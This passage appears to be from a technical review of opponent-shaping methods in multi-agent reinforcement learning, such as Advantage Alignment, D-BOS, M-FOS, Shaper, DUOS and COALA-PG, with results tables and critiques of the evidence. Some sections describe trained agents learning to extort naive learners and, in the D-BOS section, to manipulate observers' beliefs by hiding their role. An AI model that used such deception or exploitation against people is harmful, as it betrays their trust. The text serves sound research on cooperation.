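| **Agent greedy** | 2.33 / 1.33 | 1.5 / 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained with PPO learned to be greedy. When Duque and colleagues instead trained PPO agents on the sum of both players' rewards, the agents cooperated with each other but could not defend themselves against greedy ones. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and also resisted greedy opponents.

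The original version of this game keeps each player's values private. Duque and colleagues made them public because Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's value function during training, which would have given it an unfair edge over PPO if the values had stayed private. So the experiment does not show how well the method works when the agent has to guess the opponent's values. A wrong guess could reverse the sign of A₂, and the agent would then learn to reward moves it should punish.

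The second test, Commons Harvest Open, has seven players picking apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the bushes for everyone. Each player sees only a small area around itself, as raw pixels. Five copies of the trained agent played with two fixed agents that over-harvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish agent scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and the best alternative scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so it is little evidence of how reliably the method reaches that level.

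### Climate investment in InvestESG

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Investors choose which companies to fund, and companies choose how much of their capital to spend on mitigation. Mitigation makes heatwaves, droughts and heavy rain less likely for everyone.

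With the simulation's original settings, even extremely strong incentives to favour green companies hardly changed the outcome, which suggested that there was no dilemma. An analysis of a simplified version explains why. If mitigation has too little effect, it isn't worth the money even for the group, and if it has a very large effect, selfish companies pay for it themselves, so a dilemma exists only between these extremes. The study therefore multiplied the mitigation-effectiveness parameter by 70, and its results describe a climate that responds far more strongly to spending than in the original calibration.

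In this modified version, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with green incentives. The Advantage Alignment agents also reached the lowest possible climate risk while spending the least on mitigation, because they spent only when the risk peaked. They spread capital more evenly across companies. Agents trained directly on everyone's summed rewards found good policies only in groups of up to four, while Advantage Alignment still worked in groups of ten.

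The study compared Advantage Alignment and PPO under different parameter-sharing setups. All the companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one set of parameters, as did all the investors, whereas each PPO agent had its own. The study used the best version of each method, because sharing helped Advantage Alignment but hurt PPO.

With more than two players, the agent adds one product for each opponent, and every product uses the same past total. So if one company hurts the agent, the formula favours moves that hurt every other company too.

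Some of the cooperation may also come from an estimation error. While policies are improving, the critic lags behind and underestimates returns, so the agents' estimated advantages are positive on average. When an agent's past advantages sum to a positive number, it adds the others' advantages to its own, much as if it were maximising the group's reward. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* argues that this early bias keeps the agents away from bad equilibria and fades once the critic catches up. By the same reasoning, if returns fell during early training, as they do when naive learners drift towards mutual defection, the bias would make the agents work against each other.

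### D-BOS: shaping what an observer believes

In a hidden-role game, players try to work out each other's secret roles from their actions. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* introduces D-BOS, a method an agent can use to influence what the other players, called observers, believe about its role.

D-BOS assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose a spy rejects a proposed team with probability 0.6 and a loyal player with probability 0.2. If an observer considers both roles equally likely, seeing the agent reject a team raises the observer's probability that the agent is a spy from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If spies rejected teams with probability 0.3, the same rejection would raise it only to 0.6. The agent can differentiate this formula to compute how a small change in its policy would affect the observer's suspicion.

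Each update to the agent's policy takes four steps:

1. Estimate what each observer currently believes about the agent's role.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the agent's next k recorded moves.
3. Use a critic to predict the agent's return from its situation and the resulting beliefs.
4. Differentiate this prediction back through the k belief updates, and add the result to the PPO update.

The critic learns from the game's rewards which beliefs are good for the agent. The agent may therefore hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies, even though the method contains no instruction to deceive.

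### One gradient for LOLA and D-BOS

The main theorem in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* describes an opponent with an internal state η, which changes according to a differentiable rule U:

η_{t+1} = U(η_t, θ₁, ξ_t).

Here θ₁ stands for the agent's parameters and ξ_t for what the opponent observes. If J₁ is the agent's objective, its gradient is

∇J₁ = ∂J₁/∂θ₁ + (∇_{θ₁} η_t)ᵀ ∇_η J₁.

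The first term is the agent's direct effect on its objective. The second is the shaping term, which multiplies the agent's effect on the opponent's state by the effect of that state on the objective. LOLA and D-BOS fill in the formula differently:

| | LOLA | D-BOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's state, η** | Its policy parameters | Its belief about the agent's role |
| **Update rule, U** | A gradient step on its own return | Bayes' rule |
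| **Independent numbers in η** | One per parameter | One fewer than the number of roles |

The theorem follows from the chain rule, so it shows how the methods are related but not that either will work in a particular game. The two methods affect the opponent on different timescales. LOLA influences how the opponent's policy changes from one update to the next. In D-BOS's model, the observer's policy stays fixed and only its beliefs change during the game.

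### What a Bayesian observer has to know

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer needs to know how likely each role is to make each move. D-BOS takes these probabilities from the agent's own policy network and assumes that observers use the same ones. It also assumes that observers have a fixed reply to each role and mix these replies in proportion to their beliefs. If an observer took rejections as a sign of loyalty, a spy trained with D-BOS would avoid the moves that made it look loyal.

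The agent may also misjudge what an observer can see. If this causes an error of at most ε in the logarithm of each move's probability, the total error in the predicted belief is at most 2kε after k moves. The bound on the gradient error grows with k², so looking further ahead doesn't always help. This bound also becomes very large when the observer is nearly certain about a role. Both bounds assume that the observer follows Bayes' rule, so they don't cover an observer that reasons differently.

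### Results in three hidden-role games

In Rescue-the-General, a red player tries to kill a general before the blue team can rescue him. Avalon has two spies and three loyal players, who vote on teams and send them on missions that a spy can sabotage. In this variant of the usual Coin Game, a red player competes for coins with three blue observers, and its role, either altruistic or selfish, changes every episode.

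The study compares D-BOS with plain PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), an earlier method that rewards an agent for every move that hides its role. The table gives averages and standard errors for the agent that does the shaping:

| Method | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
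| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, k = 1, separate views | | 0.557 ± 0.048 | |
| D-BOS, k = 3, separate views | | 0.507 ± 0.012 | |

In the last two rows, the agent predicts what each observer sees. In the others, it assumes that everyone sees what it sees.

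Only the Avalon results with separate views give clear evidence for D-BOS. There, both versions of D-BOS won more often in each of their three training runs than PPO did in any of its three runs. In Rescue-the-General and the Coin Game, the best D-BOS averages exceed PPO's by less than one standard error of the difference. The low score for k = 5 in Rescue-the-General fits the prediction that errors build up over longer horizons.

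The study leaves out LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment on the grounds that they would take too much computation. This reason is weaker for Advantage Alignment, which needs no second derivatives and had already worked in Commons Harvest with seven players and raw pixels. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether the gains in Avalon come from modelling beliefs or from shaping in general.

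The observers in these games were neural networks that trained alongside the agent and were not constrained to follow Bayes' rule. The Avalon results therefore suggest that the rule can be a good enough approximation for opponents the agent has trained with. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* leaves open whether the learned policies would also work against unfamiliar opponents, who might draw different conclusions from the same moves.

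## Shaping learned over whole training runs: M-FOS, Shaper and DUOS

LOLA looks one learning step ahead and needs a formula for that step. An agent can do without the formula if it gets enough practice. It plays a learner from first match to last, adds up its own rewards over the whole run, and then starts again with a new learner. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of policies earn the most against learners of that kind. Lu, Willi and colleagues built M-FOS on this idea in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022).

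### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the opponent's learning run as a meta-game in which each step is a full match of the original game. The state of the meta-game is the pair of policies from the last match. The agent's move is its policy for the next match, and its reward is its return from that match. Between matches, the opponent updates its policy with whatever learning rule it has.

A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the agent's moves in this larger game. Training it takes three steps:

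1. Give both players random policies.
2. Play a match, let the opponent learn from it, and have the meta-policy choose the agent's next policy. Repeat this for the whole run, which lasts 100 matches in the matrix games.
3. Adjust the meta-policy to increase the agent's total reward over the run, and go back to step 1.

For step 3, Lu and colleagues use either PPO or a genetic algorithm, which makes many random variations of a network and keeps the best. Neither requires the derivative of the opponent's update.

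The simplified prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of LOLA shows what an agent can gain by planning over several matches. The opponent is a naive learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that cooperates with probability 0.8 in every round. The agent plays tit-for-tat in one match and always defects in the next:

| Agent's policy | Opponent's cooperation during the match | Average reward (agent / opponent) | Opponent's cooperation after learning |
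|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.80 | −1.21 / −1.18 | 0.89 |
| Always defect | 0.89 | −0.22 / −2.89 | 0.79 |

Over the two matches, the agent averages −0.71 and the opponent −2.04. The opponent could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, but it learns too slowly to protect itself. The agent can repeat the cycle, occasionally adding an extra match of tit-for-tat to restore the opponent's cooperation. If the agent considered only the current match, it would defect in the first match too and earn −0.40, and the opponent would learn to defect.

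### What M-FOS learned in the matrix games

M-FOS learned a similar pattern. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative enough, then switched back and forth between defecting and a policy that only partly reciprocated the learner's cooperation. It averaged −0.51, while the naive learner averaged −2.14. LOLA earned only −1.30 against the same learner, although it had an exact formula for the learner's next step.

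Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against LOLA and against M-MAML, a relative of Meta-MAPG that learns only a good starting policy. Their main results give the better of the two training methods for each opponent. An appendix lists them separately, with M-FOS's average reward first:

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.75 / −1.69 |
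| LOLA | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

The evidence that M-FOS exploits LOLA therefore comes from the runs that used the genetic algorithm. With PPO, the two methods cooperated. M-FOS also had an advantage because it practised against each type of opponent over many runs, while LOLA began each run with no experience of its opponent.

In matching pennies, M-FOS won an average of 0.20 points per round from a naive learner by repeatedly leading it to play predictably. LOLA moved towards the even mix of heads and tails and won only 0.02.

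The game of chicken shows why the first match can matter. LOLA tends to drive straight after a single update, which forces most learners to swerve. M-FOS started each run with a random policy, so LOLA committed to driving straight first, and M-FOS scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

In all these games, M-FOS reads the opponent's policy after every match, but not its payoffs or learning rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes this as black-box access. The designer must be able to run the opponent during training but does not need to know how its learning works.

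### Extortion and cooperation

M-FOS gains partly because the naive learner adapts slowly. To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. It enforces a linear relationship between the two players' scores that favours the extortioner.

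For example, suppose the agent cooperates with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the long-run average payoffs are −2 + 1.29y for the agent and −2 + 0.43y for the opponent. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which gives it −1.57 and the agent −0.71. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the agent gains three times as much.

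Some people give up part of their own payoff to punish an extortioner. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that none of the learners trained against M-FOS did this, except possibly M-FOS itself. When M-FOS instead maximised the average of both players' rewards, it led every opponent in the test to full cooperation. M-FOS can therefore exploit an opponent or cooperate with it, depending on the reward its designer chooses.

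Two selfish M-FOS agents also learned to cooperate, mostly through tit-for-tat, and averaged −1.01. Lu and colleagues first trained them only against naive learners, then gradually replaced those opponents with M-FOS agents. This avoids LOLA's problem of predicting an opponent that is also predicting the agent, because each agent learns from the other's behaviour.

### The amount of practice

This approach requires many learning runs. The version of M-FOS that Lee and colleagues trained for their tournaments learned each matrix game from about 4.2 million runs of 100 matches each.

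*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much practice is enough for R-FOS, a simplified version of M-FOS that divides the meta-game into a finite grid. The bound grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions in the original game, and with the number of agents. To see why, suppose the grid allows ten values for each of the five numbers in a memory-one policy. Each player then has 100,000 possible policies, which makes 10 billion pairs of policies, with 100,000 possible next policies to try from each pair.

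Fung and colleagues also found exponential growth in experiments with matching pennies. However, R-FOS has to learn about each grid cell separately, while M-FOS's neural networks can generalise between similar policies. The bound gives an amount of practice sufficient for R-FOS, but does not prove that every method needs as much.

### Shaper: one memory for the whole run

A policy for the Coin Game is a neural network with too many weights for M-FOS to take in and output directly, so Lu and colleagues split the agent into two recurrent networks. One processes the games of the last match and produces a short list of numbers, which the other uses to choose moves in the next match. This version doesn't need the opponent's policy. Against a PPO learner, it scored a total of 44.26 points over a run while the learner lost 24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each earned 20.56.

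*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the two networks with one. Its method, Shaper, is a recurrent network that keeps its memory from one match to the next and clears it only when a new learner arrives. This memory lets it react to moves within a match and track how the opponent changes between matches. Shaper needs only its own observations, and its weights stay fixed during a run. Khan and colleagues trained these weights with evolution strategies, which test many small random changes and move the weights towards those that scored well.

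They compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, which learns one fixed policy and has no memory of its own. All three faced naive learners. The last column is for "IPD in the Matrix", a prisoner's dilemma on an 8 × 8 grid. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins there, and when they meet, the mix of coins each one holds sets its probability of cooperating. Each cell gives the shaper's reward first, per round in the matrix games and per match on the grid:

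| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 / −2.8 | 0.9 / −0.9 | 22.4 / 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 / −2.3 | 0.8 / −0.8 | 15.5 / 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 / −1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 16.2 / 24.4 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0 / −2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 5.6 |

Shaper exploits the learner severely in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but on the grid both players earn about four times as much as two naive learners do. Early in a run, Shaper picks up nearly all the defect coins. The learner can then collect only cooperate coins, earns some reward from them, and keeps collecting them. The grid results depend on the shaper's training method. M-FOS earned 15.5 with evolution strategies and only 7.4 with PPO.

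Memory between matches helps when the opponent's learning changes. In one test, the opponent stopped updating after two matches, so the best reply was to stop shaping and exploit its final policy. Shaper received a reward of −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without this memory. In matching pennies with only two rounds per match, clearing the memory after each match reduced Shaper's reward from 0.5 to 0. With 100 rounds per match, clearing the memory made no difference, because Shaper could work out the opponent's current policy within the match.

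Khan and colleagues also question the Coin Game as a test of shaping. Reciprocity should require memory, but The Good Shepherd did about as well there as Shaper because the current positions often reveal what just happened. For instance, if both players and a coin share a square, both players have probably just taken a coin there. A skilled agent can also take every coin before a beginner reaches it, which leaves the beginner nothing to learn from. A high score can therefore reflect speed rather than influence over the opponent's learning.

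### DUOS: a learned update rule

In M-FOS and Shaper, the trained network decides directly how the agent plays. DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead learns a rule for updating a separate policy. The agent starts each run with a random policy and plays matches of 20 rounds. After each match the rule reads the following for each of the five memory-one situations:

- the share of rounds in which the situation occurred
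- how often the opponent cooperated there
- the agent's current probability of cooperating there
- the agent's average reward there

The rule also receives the agent's payoff table and average reward for the match, and it has a memory of earlier matches. It then changes the log-odds of cooperating in each situation by at most 1. If the agent cooperates half the time in some situation, one update can raise this to 73% or lower it to 27%.

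Lee and colleagues train the rule on runs of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training weight goes to matches against a copy of the agent, 40% to naive learners, and 10% each to opponents that almost always cooperate and opponents that almost always defect. To find better updates, they add random noise to the updates and play four runs from the same starting policies. They then train the rule to make an update more likely if the later matches in that run went better than in the other three. Like M-FOS, this method doesn't require differentiating through the opponent's learning.

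DUOS's training is less restricted than its deployed rule. Training requires access to the opponent's policy because it uses the exact expected return against that policy. In matches between copies, each copy also receives credit for the average of both players' returns. DUOS's cooperation with itself therefore comes partly from this shared goal, not only from selfish reciprocity.

In a further stage, Lee and colleagues make the rule harder to exploit by training a new opponent specifically to beat it, adding that opponent to the mix, and training the rule again. They repeat this six times. In matching pennies, this reduced a newly trained exploiter's gain from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reduction was small and statistically unclear.

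### Does DUOS change how its opponent learns?

In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, while a defector gets 5 points against a cooperator, who gets 0. When DUOS plays a naive learner, both cooperate about half the time in the first match. By the last of 50 matches, the learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.

This could simply mean that DUOS ends up with a policy to which cooperation is the best reply, such as an extortion strategy. To test this, Lee and colleagues reran each run with DUOS's final policy in place from the first match onwards. The learner started from the same policy as before:

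| DUOS's policy | Learner's cooperation in the last match | DUOS's points per round in the last match |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every match | 92.9% | 4.39 |
| Final policy throughout | 14.1% | 1.37 |

A learner trained against only the final policy learns to defect, so the learner's cooperation must come from the sequence of policies before it. This is good evidence of shaping. The naive learner also updates faster than any that DUOS was trained with, so the rule does not depend on one particular learning rate. But the control doesn't show how closely DUOS adapts to the individual learner. Replaying the sequence of policies from a different run would test whether a fixed sequence has the same effect.

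### What each tournament entrant reads

Lee and colleagues then held a tournament in each of four matrix games and the Coin Game. In the matrix games, every pair of methods played many runs of 50 matches. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* both shape a fitted model of the opponent, and the asterisk marks a variant that uses exact returns. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that reads moves instead of policies. Reciprocator adds a reward tied to the opponent's returns. COALA-PG* is a reconstruction of a method that uses the history of play to infer how its partner learns.

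During the matrix-game tournaments they had access to the following:

| Entrant | Opponent's moves | Opponent's policy | Opponent's payoffs | Assumed learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Last match | No | No | None |
| Shaper | Whole run | No | No | None |
| COALA-PG* | Whole run | No | No | None |
| M-FOS-H | Last match | No | No | None |
| M-FOS | Not used | Given | No | None |
| LOLA-OM | Last match | Fitted | Yes | Naive step |
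| POLA-OM* | Last match | Fitted | Yes | Naive step |
| Reciprocator | 2,048 practice matches per update | Given | Yes | None |
| Naive learner | Not used | Given | No | None |

DUOS also takes its own payoff matrix as input, which Shaper does not. The table leaves out what the methods used in training. M-FOS, Shaper and DUOS had all trained against naive learners before the tournament, while LOLA-OM and POLA-OM* had no prior training.

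### The scores

Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores in each game so that the best entrant gets 1 and the worst 0. The table lists the six methods that played all four matrix games. The last column comes from separate matches between copies of the same method, averaged over the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Mean | Self-play mean |
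|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| LOLA-OM | 0.659 | 0.350 | 0.690 | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.499 |
| Shaper | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 0.641 | 0.442 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.557 | 0.349 |
| POLA-OM* | 0.386 | 0.708 | 0.005 | 0.925 | 0.506 | 0.306 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.414 | 0.327 |

DUOS has the highest mean even though it played chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma. The rescaling exaggerates some gaps, though. In chicken the raw scores ran only from 1.34 to 1.56 points per round, so 0.22 points separate a rescaled score of 0 from a score of 1. The rescaled scores also depend on which methods take part. DUOS came first in the chicken tournament before Lee and colleagues added Shaper, and third afterwards.

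In self-play, two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, and in 99.8% by the end of the run. The comparison with the other methods is less informative, because the M-FOS and Shaper entrants had trained only against naive learners. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS on its original self-play schedule, it scored slightly higher than DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma (1.028, with DUOS's score normalised to 1).

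### High scores and won matches

DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the ranking counts an agent's own points and ignores the margin. For example, DUOS lost to LOLA-OM by 2.58 points per round to 2.76, but still earned more than M-FOS, which beat LOLA-OM by 1.66 to 1.53. The highest single score, however, came from exploitation, with DUOS earning 3.96 points per round against the naive learner's 0.90. Without the naive learner's matches, DUOS still comes first, but its lead over LOLA-OM falls from 0.22 to 0.10 points per round.

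The result was the opposite in the stag hunt, where DUOS earned more than its opponent in every pairing but ranked fifth of the seven methods. A player can beat its opponent only by hunting hare, which earns 3 points, while the other hunts stag and gets nothing. Two stag hunters tie at 4 points each, and the leading methods reached this outcome more often.

In chicken, M-FOS, Shaper and DUOS usually drove straight, so DUOS earned about 0.1 points per round against the other two. The naive learner swerved and earned 0.98. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on chicken itself and entered it in the tournament without Shaper. It learned to yield and scored 2.11 instead of 1.81, but it fell from first place to third because its yielding helped its opponents even more.

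### How far the results go

DUOS did not shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one, so Lee and colleagues allowed the rule only to shrink or reverse ordinary gradient steps, depending on which coins the players had last collected. The trained rule left the steps almost unchanged, so DUOS was an ordinary policy-gradient learner. It came third of five, behind Shaper and M-FOS.

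The tournament comes from an unreviewed preprint whose authors designed the winning method. As precautions, they set almost all the pass marks for their copies of the other methods before testing them, and they published the results in which DUOS did badly. But Lee and colleagues excluded two of the strongest alternatives, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, after trying to reproduce their results. LOQA reproduced its original prisoner's dilemma result in one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the released code, and Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. The ranking therefore doesn't show how DUOS compares with either method. The copy of Shaper also fell slightly short of its pass mark in the prisoner's dilemma, which may have lowered its score there.

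No entrant in the tournament simply fits a model of its opponent and plays the best response to that model. Such an entrant could have competed with the same information as DUOS, since it needs only the observed moves and its own payoffs. Without one, the tournament results cannot separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of responding well to the opponent's current behaviour.

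## Agents that infer their partner from context

An agent can adapt to its opponent through in-context learning, in which its behaviour changes with the history of play while its weights stay fixed. It does not need to fit a separate model of the opponent. In a recurrent network, the weights determine how the network's memory changes after each round and which action it takes next. After training against enough different opponents, the network can defect against an unconditional cooperator and cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, because its memory differs after playing each of them.

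DRON's designer chose which statistics described the opponent, whereas in in-context learning, training determines what the network stores. But the opponent's moves are part of the history, so the opponent can influence what the agent infers and how it then behaves.

### COALA-PG: credit for later matches

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a set-up like Shaper's, in which a recurrent network keeps its memory across many successive matches while its naive opponents learn. Meulemans and colleagues train the network with a policy gradient, whereas Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies.

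This gradient makes a move more likely if high rewards follow it, including rewards in later matches, after the opponent has learned from that move. The new method, COALA-PG, avoids LOLA's second derivatives because the opponent takes a real learning step instead of a simulated one.

Learners usually update on a batch of matches played in parallel. Suppose a naive learner averages over 100 matches. One cooperative move by the agent has only a hundredth of the effect it would have on an update from a single match, but the updated policy then applies in all 100 of the next matches. A method that credits the move only with later rewards in its own sequence of matches leaves out 99% of the shaping effect.

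COALA-PG therefore gives each move this credit, where B is the number of parallel matches:

(1/B) × [rewards still to come in the same match + rewards from all later matches in all B sequences]

The method estimates the gradient by multiplying each move's score by its credit and adding up the results. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. They argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current match, which obscures the benefit of shaping.

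Like Shaper, a COALA-PG agent needs only its own observations, but it has to train with real learners over many runs.

### Why mixed groups cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues first studied the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started by always defecting. When two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other, they began to cooperate.

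Training groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents update only after a whole run, so without naive learners in the group, no agent sees an opponent learn from its moves. Naive learners make extortion more rewarding than mutual defection, and the presence of other learning-aware agents then makes cooperation more rewarding than extortion.

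This also suggests why LOLA agents cooperate with each other. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's real parameters. After a few simulated steps, this learner still behaves much like a LOLA agent, so the gradient reflects both a naive learner and a LOLA agent. After many steps, the learner no longer resembles a LOLA agent. LOLA agents with 20 look-ahead steps tried to extort each other and earned little, and a new naive learner trained against one of their final policies gave in to the extortion. LOLA did better with many look-ahead steps when Meulemans and colleagues added the ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy.

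The same pattern appeared when the agents were recurrent networks and estimated their gradients from play. COALA-PG agents encouraged naive learners to cooperate early in a run and exploited them towards the end. In mixed groups they cooperated with each other without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Agents trained with the M-FOS update ended up defecting. Lu and colleagues had achieved cooperation with M-FOS, but they used memory-one policies and exact returns.

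Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, where two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather leave the cleaning to the other, and can "zap" the other to freeze it temporarily. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to clean more and zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with the other methods. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other. The results come from five training runs per method. The naive learners started with some training because they would otherwise have learned too slowly.

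### Training against varied partners

A COALA-PG agent still relies on opponents that update their weights between matches. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this reliance is unnecessary, because an agent that adapts within a match is already a kind of naive learner. Such an agent's memory adapts to the opponent within a match, while its weights change slowly over many matches.

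They trained recurrent networks on 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues. Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against memory-one opponents that never learned and whose five probabilities of cooperating were random. No label identified the opponent.

They tried two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard single-agent method that treats the opponent as part of the environment. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains one network to predict the agent's own actions, its observations and its rewards. The observations include the opponent's moves. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds inside this network to estimate the value Q of each action, and then acts according to

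new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(βQ).

With β at 0.01, an action worth 10 points more than the alternative gets 11% higher odds than the network predicted. The agent plays 20,000 matches this way, then a new network trains on all the matches so far. This cycle repeats 30 times. The network contains a response model because the simulated opponent reacts to the agent's simulated moves.

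With both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training made them defect instead:

- **No fixed opponents.** The networks trained only against each other.
- **Labelled opponents.** At the start of each match, the agent received a fixed opponent's exact policy, or a string of zeros if the opponent was another learning network.

With labels, the agents knew more about their opponents but ended up with lower rewards. An agent that knows its opponent's policy from the start doesn't need to infer it from play. It can also learn a separate way to play against other learning networks, so what it learns from the fixed opponents may not carry over.

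The effect of removing the fixed opponents is harder to interpret for PPI, because Weis and colleagues changed its initial training at the same time. PPI's network normally learns first from 200,000 matches between random memory-one players, and they replaced these with random moves. Either change could have caused the defection. A2C has no such preliminary stage, so its result is easier to attribute to the missing opponents.

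Neither test shows that extortion produces the cooperation. Some of the random opponents reward cooperation, so the agents might learn from them to reciprocate and then apply the habit to each other, which labels would also prevent.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues therefore tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed memory-one opponents. Within a single match, it learned to play close to the best response to each one.
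2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the points.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Both cooperated more as each match went on, and their weights then changed in the same direction.

In the second step, the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point mutual cooperation would have given it. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25. It played irregularly, which Weis and colleagues take as a sign that it had found a more complex weakness in the frozen agent than the one ordinary extortion exploits.

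Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, note that two players with fixed extortion strategies drive each other to mutual defection. The third step can end differently because the agents of Weis and colleagues keep learning. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round. From then on, each cooperates with probability 0.75 after the other has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Cooperation soon dies out, and each earns about 4 points over 100 rounds. If one player raises its probability to 1, its total rises to about 6 because cooperation lasts longer. A selfish learner therefore has a reason to become less extortionate. Once it returns every cooperative move, the other player has even more to gain by doing the same.

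This step was less reliable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training.

The separate steps show that each link is possible, but not that the same sequence occurs when everything happens at once. The best evidence that it does comes from partway through mixed training, when both PPI and A2C agents tried to extort other learning agents early in a match, and cooperation then increased. They mostly defected against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate.

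Weis and colleagues also study where PPI's training can settle. The network's predictions determine how the agent plays, and that play produces the data for the next network. Weis and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, there is a point where no small change to the network would improve its predictions of the resulting play. They do not show that training reaches such a point, or that the agents cooperate there.

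### Accurate modellers are easier to extort

An extortioner relies on its opponent to respond sensibly. If it cooperates after three quarters of the opponent's cooperative moves and never after a defection, a modeller that has worked out this rule cooperates every time. The extortioner then earns 1.25 points per round and the modeller 0.5.

If the extortioner returns only 55% of cooperative moves, it can earn 1.45 and leave the modeller 0.1. Cooperation is still the best response, but the modeller needs more evidence to recognise this, because it gains from cooperating only if the extortioner returns more than half of its cooperative moves. After ten such moves, there is about a 50% chance that the modeller has seen no more than half returned, so it may give up. After 100 moves, the chance is about 18%. The extortioner can therefore demand more from a quick, accurate modeller, which learns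 more predictably and is more likely to recognise that a small gain is better than none.

Refusing to adapt fully can protect against this. Chen and Fu identify "unbending" strategies, which make a fair split the extortioner's most profitable choice. For example, an opponent could always cooperate after the extortioner cooperates, but forgive only a quarter of its defections. The long-run points per round are as follows, with the extortioner's first:

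| Opponent | Extortioner returns 75% of cooperation | Extortioner returns all cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.25 / 0.50 | 1 / 1 |
| Forgives a quarter of defections | 0.71 / 0.29 | 1 / 1 |

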